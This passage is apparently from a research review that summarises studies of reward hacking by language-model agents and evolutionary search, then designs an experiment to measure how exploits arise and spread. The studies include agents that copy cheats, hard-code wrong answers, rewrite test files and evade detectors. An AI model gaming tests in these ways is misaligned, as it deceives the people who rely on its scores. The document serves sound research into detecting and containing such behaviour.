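All three transaction exploits took over the top of their archives. Oved and colleagues found no valid program there to credit, and they dropped those runs from the comparison. The audit can't show that exploits always take over, because it looked only at programs that took the lead and would have missed exploits that appeared and died out.

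Ishibashi and colleagues use a second agent to read each candidate after scoring and keep suspected exploits out of the pool of parents. This limits how far an exploit spreads but cannot prevent the search from discovering it in the first place.

### Spread by imitation

Language models can also learn an exploit by reading about it, without editing the program that contains it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade special code for the tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, usually by returning the wrong answer for that input.

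Vaid's results separate the discovery of exploits from their spread between agents. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 percent of agents in the first round of team runs, when the shared record of submissions was still empty. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When this sentence was added to the single agents' instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, and removing it from the team instructions left only 4 of 68 team agents cheating.

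Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A larger population is more likely to include a cheater even if each agent's own tendency to cheat stays the same. If each agent has a 7 percent chance of cheating on its own, at least one member cheats in 25 percent of teams of four and 69 percent of teams of sixteen, and the other members can then see that cheat and copy it.

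Cheating can spread through imitation without selection. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw no labels showing which submissions had been accepted, and high scores did not lead to extra copies. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated still rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

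Rejecting an exploit may therefore not be enough to contain it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. In an evolutionary search, a score of zero would keep an exploit from becoming a parent, but the model could still copy it if a later prompt included the failed program. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

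In AgenticEvolve, agents run separate populations but can read programs from the others. Of 215 submissions made after an agent read one of these programs, 36 were identical to a program the agent had read. Keeping populations separate therefore prevents exploits from spreading only if agents cannot read each other's programs.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the high copying rates are weak evidence of how often exploits arise. The total of about 20,000 counts some agents once per round. Agents in a network also influence one another, so the comparison of neighbors rests on 12 independent networks. Results varied widely by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

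## How a decisive experiment would be designed

Each audit measured exploits at a single budget, with whatever flaws the scorer happened to have. A decisive experiment would vary the budget, use scorers with known flaws, and repeat every search often enough to estimate the share of runs that find an exploit. The main design is for random-mutation search, with a smaller version for searches in which a language model writes the candidates.

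### The budget grid

Three population sizes and three numbers of generations give nine budgets. The table shows the evaluations per run.

| Population N | 25 generations | 100 generations | 400 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 625 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |

Three of the cells use 10,000 evaluations and differ only in how the search divides them. If the share of runs with an exploit is about the same in all three, the total number of evaluations is what matters. A higher share with 25 candidates and 400 generations would suggest that the exploit needs many generations to develop. A higher share with 400 candidates and 25 generations would suggest that small populations lose the diversity they need to find it. A study that only increased N could not separate these explanations, because the total number of evaluations would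 rise too.

Three sets of runs, one for each population size, can cover all nine combinations of population size and generation count. Researchers run each population for 400 generations and log its state at generations 25 and 100. This works only if the planned length of a run does not affect how the search behaves. Some algorithms explore less as the end of the budget approaches, so the first 25 generations of a long run would differ from a complete 25-generation run. Researchers keep the selection rule, mutation rate and number of trials per candidate the same in all runs, and do not stop a run early when a candidate reaches the top score.

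With 62 runs at each population size, the grid takes 13 million evaluations per task. If each evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, that is about 36 hours on one processor. Using a language model to generate the programs would add to the cost. Ishibashi and colleagues report that 1,487 programs from OpenEvolve cost $27 with a small model, so the full grid would cost about $236,000 per task. Limiting both dimensions to 5, 20 and 80 would reduce this to about $9,500 and still leave three cells with equal totals, now of 400 evaluations. Coding agents that test their own work cost much more, at $391 for 452 programs, so even the reduced grid would cost about $450,000 with them.

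### Many independent starts

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues show how much a conclusion can depend on the number of starts. For every number of starts k and every number of steps t, they used their logged runs to calculate the average best score over all possible sets of k runs cut off at step t. This covers every split of the budget between starts and steps without new runs.

On the PRISM task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 starts of 196 steps, whereas OpenEvolve did best with 36 starts of 22 steps. The ranking of the strategies also changed with the number of starts. A comparison of exploit rates could reverse in the same way, so an experiment that used only one start per setting would be unreliable, even if that start ran for many steps.

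More starts also make a rare exploit more likely to turn up. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs on transaction scheduling ended with the exploit that schedules one transaction out of every 100. The chance of including at least one of those two runs is 15 percent in a random sample of three of the forty, 44 percent in a sample of ten, and 76 percent in a sample of twenty.

Researchers can use the same logs to compare one large search with many small ones. Sixteen runs with a population of 25 use 160,000 evaluations, as much as one run with a population of 400. If 5 percent of the small runs find an exploit, at least one of sixteen will do so 56 percent of the time. A large search is therefore more prone to exploits than sixteen small ones only if more than 56 percent of large runs find one. But replaying logs cannot show how population size affects a run, so each population size needs its own runs.

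### Planted loopholes of graded difficulty

Planted loopholes let researchers choose how hard an exploit is to find. The curve of discovery rate against budget will be flat if every loophole is so easy that all runs find it at the smallest budget, or so hard that none find it at the largest. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* hid the answer to a word-guessing game at six levels of difficulty, from an openly accessible file to an encrypted one deep in a crowded directory. Hack rates fell with each level, and the drop was abrupt for two of the five models, which hacked in every game at the easiest level and in none at the others.

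Three loopholes of differing difficulty would cover the whole range of the grid. The table gives the share of runs that would find each if every evaluation were an independent draw.

| Chance per draw | 625 evaluations | 10,000 evaluations | 160,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 10% | 80% |

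Each grade of exploit needs two versions, one in which partial exploits raise the score and one in which they do not. Evolution should find the version with partial credit much sooner than independent draws would. Runs without inheritance would provide this comparison and confirm that the grades are right.

Researchers can calculate the chance per draw from the mutation rates when mutation is random, but with a language model they have to measure how often the model writes the exploit and how often the scorer accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found that both numbers matter when reinforcement learning trains a model against a language-model judge. In 5 of its 12 main runs, the exploit that took over was neither the one the model tried most often nor the one the judge accepted most readily. Combining the two numbers predicted which exploit would take over, and roughly when it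 would appear, in all six runs of a further test with two rare exploits.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested whether planted bugs are realistic by running eight fuzzers for a total of 733,000 processor-hours. On 16 test programs, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of at least 50 natural bugs already reported in the same software.

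Most of the planted bugs were easy to reach. In three of the programs, 172 of 204 were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The tool that planted them follows a known input through the program and inserts bugs along its path, which guarantees that each bug is reachable. Bundt and colleagues argue that the effort needed to find such bugs grows linearly, while the effort needed to find remote natural bugs grows exponentially. An exploit experiment with loopholes close to the starting program could therefore greatly underestimate the budget needed to find a natural exploit.

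The comparison exaggerates the difference, though. Most of the natural bugs needed a memory-error detector that was switched off, and 17 of them needed command-line options that the fuzzers never used. Years of testing had also removed the easy natural bugs from some of these programs. The result therefore shows only that planted bugs are easier to find than the natural bugs that remain. It may not apply to a new scorer, which is more like new software because nobody has searched it for flaws yet.

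How hard a loophole is to find also depends on the information available to the search method. Many of the planted bugs are triggered only by one particular four-byte value. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of the 861 bugs without a list of constants taken from the program, and 655 with one. A language model trained on descriptions of similar loopholes may have the same kind of advantage, so a loophole that is hard to find by random mutation may be easy to find with a model.

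*Magma* (2020), a set of test programs for fuzzers, uses real bugs instead. Its developers put bugs that programmers had already fixed back into current versions of the software. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that three fuzzers triggered 43 of 127 bugs in the updated collection within 24 hours. Fuzzers can therefore find some real bugs, although the developers had used fuzzing to confirm some of the original bugs, which favors bugs that fuzzers can find.

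Researchers could restore exploits in the same way. Candidates include the transaction scorer that ignored missing transactions and the load-balancing scorer that Cheng's group repaired. But earlier searches found the known flaws, and somebody noticed and reported them, so they probably include too many that are easy to find and conspicuous. A language model's training data may also describe them.

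In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) object to artificial loopholes because such tests should avoid artificiality. They use an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can edit both its answer file and the test file, as coding agents often can in practice. The true score is exact, takes little computation, and is never used in training. But the team chose to make the test file editable, so this loophole is arguably planted too, although it copies a real weakness.

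The experiment should use planted loopholes to measure discovery curves accurately at known difficulty, and restored flaws to test whether curves of the same shape occur in scorers that nobody designed to be exploited.

### A patched twin for every task

Each flawed scorer needs a copy that differs only in having the flaw repaired. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used such pairs in reinforcement learning. It trained models with and without a loophole, and counted a response as a hack only if it earned the reward with the loophole and failed without it. Researchers can apply the same test in evolutionary search by rescoring every suspected exploit on the repaired copy.

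Experimenters should also run complete searches on the twin, to show what a search without exploits would have achieved with the same budget. The figures below are invented.

| Evaluations | Flawed scorer: winner's proxy score | Flawed scorer: winner's true score | Patched twin: winner's true score | Severity | Loss compared with honest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
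| 160,000 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

The same exploit wins at both budgets, so severity is the same. But the user loses more from the flaw at the larger budget, because a search that didn't exploit it would have made better use of the extra budget.

Wahi suggests subtracting the gap that existed before optimization, so that a scorer's initial inaccuracy is not mistaken for exploitation. The gap on the twin can also be subtracted, because search can widen the gap through overfitting even when it exploits no flaw. If the gap grows to 8 points on the twin and 60 on the flawed scorer, only 52 points are due to the flaw.

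Repairing a scorer to make the twin can cause it to reject good solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write extra tests to block known exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct solution. Rajan ran eight of the tests that another model had reviewed and judged would work, and only one did. Every repaired scorer should therefore accept a set of known honest solutions before the experiment begins.

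### Which tasks to include

If researchers choose tasks because someone has already exploited them, the results are weak evidence about other tasks. A better method is to define a population of tasks, sample from it at random, and report how many of the sampled scorers have a flaw that anyone can find.

Rajan's audit comes close to this. Rajan asked a language model to write wrong patches that would still pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The model succeeded on 14 tasks, which Rajan reports as 28.5 percent. Even if the tasks were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 18 to 42 percent. The tasks also came from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rate in the other 10 could be quite different.

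The rate also depended on the attacker's budget. A single attempt per task found exploits in 9 tasks, and two further rounds, which used the failure messages from earlier attempts, found exploits in 5 more. This short search does not prove that the other 35 tasks have no exploits. On a second benchmark, single attempts found exploits in 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result.

The audit also shows why the number of tasks matters. Rajan compared 134 submissions from different models and found that their pass rates averaged 14 percentage points higher on the exploitable tasks than on others of similar difficulty. The confidence interval of 12 to 16 points treats the models as independent, but all of them faced the same 49 tasks. If average pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing 14 tasks with 35 gives a standard error of about 9 points. The difference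 could then be due to which tasks happened to be exploitable.

Running one task 62 times gives a lot of information about that task but little about the population of tasks. If half of the variation between runs comes from the task, those 62 runs are worth about as much for estimating the average across tasks as single runs on two different tasks. The experiment should therefore have two parts. In the first, six planted loopholes and a few restored flaws each get 62 runs per population size, to measure the shape of the curves. In the second, a random sample of perhaps 60 tasks gets five runs each, to estimate how often curves of that kind occur.

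### False alarms that look like a trend

In a large search, even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest candidates, it will report about 100 false exploits for every 100,000 honest candidates.

Counting runs instead of candidates makes the problem worse. Even if there were no exploits, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per candidate would produce a textbook discovery curve: 46 percent of runs would appear to contain an exploit after 625 evaluations, 92 percent after 2,500 and practically all after 10,000.

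*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well three kinds of detector work on 154 programming problems. The agents could see and edit the test files, but up to 30 percent of the tests were hidden.

| Detector | What it catches | Errors in *EvilGenie* |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Programs that pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones | Of 14 flagged programs, 7 were reward hacks, 3 were shortcuts that do not work in general and 4 were honest attempts |
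| Check for edited test files | Tampering with the tests | Also flagged an agent that deleted the test files after passing them |
| Language model as judge (GPT-5) | Suspicious code | Flagged 1 percent of honest programs and missed 2 of 12 reward hacks |

The judge missed two of 12 cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 2 to 48 percent. Human reviewers mainly checked programs that at least one detector had flagged, so exploits that every detector missed would not count as misses. Gabor and colleagues also cite a test by the evaluation organization METR in which a judge missed the same share of hacks but wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of honest work.

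Held-out tests can also miss exploits. Three of Claude's programs used shortcuts that passed every held-out test because the test cases were poorly chosen. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so a study that checks only successful candidates would miss them. Such a program would not win an evolutionary search, but it could be a step towards an exploit that does.

Tampering checks can miss exploits that alter a file they don't cover. In *Countdown-Code*, one model almost always rewrote the test so that it accepted anything, while another changed the puzzle's target number to match an answer it could calculate. Checking only the test file would have caught the first model but missed the second.

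Rescoring a candidate on the patched twin is the best way to confirm a suspected exploit. The experiment can flag candidates with detectors that need little compute and rescore only those. For planted loopholes, a purpose-built check can test directly whether a candidate used the loophole.

The searches on the twin also measure the false-alarm rate, because the planted flaw does not exist there and any report of a program exploiting it is a false alarm. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* ran its detectors on 12,500 reference solutions and got no false alarms. That rules out rates above about 0.024 percent, which would still allow up to about 38 false alarms in a run of 160,000 evaluations. Evolved programs may also look stranger than reference solutions, so programs from the twin are a more realistic test.

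Missed exploits matter most if they become harder to recognize as the budget grows. OpenEvolve's best transaction program dropped about 45 of 100 transactions in one workload and completed the other two workloads. It scored 4,973, only 13 percent more than EvoX's best complete schedule, so a detector that flags extraordinary scores would miss it. Researchers can test whether the detection rate changes with budget by inserting known exploits of varying subtlety into the logs at each budget without telling the reviewers.

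### Recording each candidate

*SimHack* (2026) labels every program as "hack", "correct", or "other". The "other" label covers ordinary failures, so that programs that simply fail are not counted as exploits. The experiment also needs a rule for programs that tamper with the test but still do the task. In *EvilGenie*, for example, Gemini edited the test script and still submitted a correct solution. This is not an exploit by the definition used here, because the program achieves the true objective, but the log should record the tampering.

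*Magma* distinguishes between reaching faulty code, triggering the fault and detecting it. In one case, fuzzers reached the faulty code within 10 seconds but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger the bug. An exploit experiment can log when a candidate first reaches the flawed part of the scorer, when one first gains score from the flaw and when a detector first flags it. If many runs reach the flaw without gaining from it, they may be close to discovering an exploit even though the exploit count is zero.

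The check must not help the search. *Magma* avoids ordinary if-statements in its bug checks, because a coverage-guided fuzzer would treat the extra branch as new code and try to reach it. In a search that uses a language model, the check should not appear in any files or error messages the model can read.

Each evaluation should start from a fresh copy of the scorer. Otherwise one exploit can change the scores of other candidates, as happened when a program deleted the stored answers and every later candidate got a perfect score.

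### Stopping exploits from breeding

The discovery and spread of exploits need to be measured separately, which an extra set of runs can do. In these runs, the search scores every candidate as usual but never uses a detected exploit as a parent.

Ishibashi and colleagues' search system, Vesper, already does this with an AI reviewer. They tested it on packing 26 circles into a square, where the best known results are about 2.636. With the larger of two models and no reviewer, the recorded scores exceeded 10 billion. With the reviewer, the best scores were 2.631 and 2.636. The reviewer flagged 7.8 percent of the larger model's programs in one setting, 16.6 percent in another where agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, and none of the smaller model's programs.

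These rates come from two runs per setting, too few to estimate reliably how often a run contains an exploit. If neither run contains one, the true share of runs that do could still be as high as 78 percent. The rates also cannot establish whether access to the database caused the higher rate. The reviewer used part of the token budget, and the larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with the reviewer than without it. An experiment comparing the two arms should therefore give each the same number of evaluations and report token use separately.

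Until a run finds its first exploit, the barring arm and the ordinary arm follow the same procedure. Their first discoveries should therefore come at similar times, and a clear difference would point to a mistake in the setup. If the times are similar, researchers can combine the arms to measure first discovery with 124 runs instead of 62. After the first exploit, any difference between the arms comes from letting exploits reproduce.

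The barring arm can also show how often non-exploiting parents produce the same exploit again. In the ordinary arm, copies of the exploit soon fill the population and hide later discoveries of it.

For a clean comparison, the filter should bar only complete exploits, because barring partial ones would change the search before the first discovery. The researchers also have to remove barred programs from any record the model can read, since Vaid's agents often copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. The search will still favor any exploits the filter misses, so the researchers need a different detector to measure the result.

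### Runs that find nothing

The run is the unit of analysis because candidates within a run share ancestors. For each run, the researchers record the evaluation at which the first exploit appears. Many runs will end without an exploit. These runs are censored, meaning that an exploit might have appeared later, at an unknown point.

Leaving out censored runs makes exploits seem faster and more common than they are. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, keeps them in. Its basic tool is the survival curve S(n), the share of runs that are still free of exploits after n evaluations. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it by multiplying together, for every evaluation count at which a discovery occurs,

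1 − (runs that find an exploit at that point) / (runs still going without one)

Suppose two of five runs find exploits, one at 2,000 evaluations and the other at 6,000. Of the three that find none, one crashes at 4,000 and two reach 10,000. At 2,000 evaluations, one of five runs finds an exploit, so S, the estimated probability of having found no exploit, falls to 0.8. At 6,000, one of the three remaining runs finds one, so S falls to 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53. The estimated chance of an exploit by 10,000 evaluations is therefore 47 percent. Counting the crashed run as safe would give 40 percent, and ignoring it would give 50.

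The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to how close they were to an exploit. If tampering with the scorer tends to crash runs, that assumption fails, and the researchers should examine each crash.

*Magma* used survival curves with ten repeats for each combination of fuzzer and program. The curves helped reveal that the fuzzers' ranking changed with trial length. Honggfuzz triggered bugs faster in the 24-hour trials, but in the seven-day trials another fuzzer, MOpt-AFL, triggered 11 more bugs that honggfuzz never did.

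The hazard is the chance that the next evaluation produces the first exploit in a run that has none so far:

h(n) = [S(n − 1) − S(n)] / S(n − 1)

To estimate the hazard over a stretch of the search, the researchers divide the number of first discoveries by the number of evaluations in runs that were still free of exploits. If 60 such runs each continue for another 10,000 evaluations and 6 find an exploit, the hazard is roughly 6 in 600,000, or 1 in 100,000 per evaluation.

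The hazard is a better test of the effect of budget than the cumulative share of runs with exploits, because the hazard can fall as well as rise.

### How many runs

To compare two population sizes, researchers need enough runs to tell a real difference from chance. For exploit rates p₁ and p₂ with average p, the usual formula gives the number of runs in each group as

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

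The constants correspond to a 5 percent chance of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10 and 30 percent, the formula gives 62 runs per group, and smaller differences require far more.

| Exploit rates to distinguish | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |

These figures apply to one comparison chosen in advance. A good choice is the population of 25 against the population of 400, both at 10,000 evaluations. If the researchers test every pair of cells and report the largest difference, the chance of a false positive will be well above 5 percent.

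The ability to detect a change in the hazard depends on the number of discoveries, not just the number of runs. Detecting a doubling between two stretches with equal numbers of evaluations takes about 65 discoveries in total. Since each run can have only one first discovery, 62 runs can provide at most 62, which is another reason to combine the ordinary and barring arms.

If the true exploit rate were 10 percent per run, 30 runs would still produce no exploits 4 percent of the time. Even 62 runs without an exploit are compatible with a rate of nearly 5 percent.

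### Rising, constant or falling hazard

The next table shows three possible results for the population of 400. In each case, 10 percent of runs have found an exploit by 10,000 evaluations.

| Hazard | 10,000 evaluations | 20,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising in proportion to n | 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| Constant | 10% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| Falling in proportion to 1/√n | 10% | 14% | 19% | 34% |

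Independent draws would produce a constant hazard, so observing one would suggest that inheritance neither helps nor hinders discovery, and that the number of evaluations is the right measure of budget for this exploit. A rising hazard would favor gradual build-up, in which early changes bring the population closer to the exploit. Researchers could confirm this by checking whether the hazard rises only for loopholes whose partial versions earn a higher score.

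If the hazard falls on a single task, that would suggest that runs settle into areas from which the exploit is hard to reach. To test this explanation, the experiment would add fresh random candidates to half of the runs that are still free of exploits. If the hazard falls only in the average over many tasks, a simpler explanation is that the easily exploited tasks drop out first. The analysis needs a separate curve for each task to distinguish these cases.

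The constant and falling cases differ by only about three runs out of 62 at 20,000 evaluations, compared with about 29 at 160,000, so it would be easy to choose the wrong shape from a short experiment.

None of these results would justify a prediction far beyond the largest budget, because the scorer may have a rarer flaw. The 62 largest runs total 9.9 million evaluations, so they would have a 37 percent chance of missing a flaw that turns up once in 10 million evaluations. Good-Turing estimates do not remove this problem, because they only indicate what another run of the same length might find. A hazard can also change abruptly when the search finds a new kind of design.

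Researchers can still test how well a curve predicts exploit discovery at a modestly larger search budget. They would fit the curve to the first 40,000 evaluations, publish a forecast for 160,000, and then open the remaining logs. An accurate forecast would support forecasting over a similar fourfold range on similar tasks.

### What a published case should report

Most teams that come across an exploit will not run this experiment, but their reports could still contribute to estimates of exploit rates. Current practice often omits the information those estimates need. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *EvalSafetyGap* also calls for reporting results at attempt budgets fixed in advance.

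At a minimum, a report of an exploit in evolutionary search should include:

- the flaw, how the candidate used it, and a copy of the candidate and the scorer
- the population size, generations, trials per candidate, total evaluations and, where a language model took part, tokens
- the number of independent runs, including abandoned runs, pilot runs and runs without an exploit
- the number of runs that found the exploit and the number that returned it as their winner
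- the evaluation at which it first appeared in each run, and the point at which every other run stopped
- which candidates the team checked, how it checked them, and the known rates of false alarms and misses
- the exploit's proxy and true scores, and the true score of an honest winner at the same budget
- what happened when the team repaired the flaw and repeated the search.

A team that has done only three runs should still report them, because twenty such teams using the same task and settings would together supply almost as many runs as the full experiment uses for one population size.
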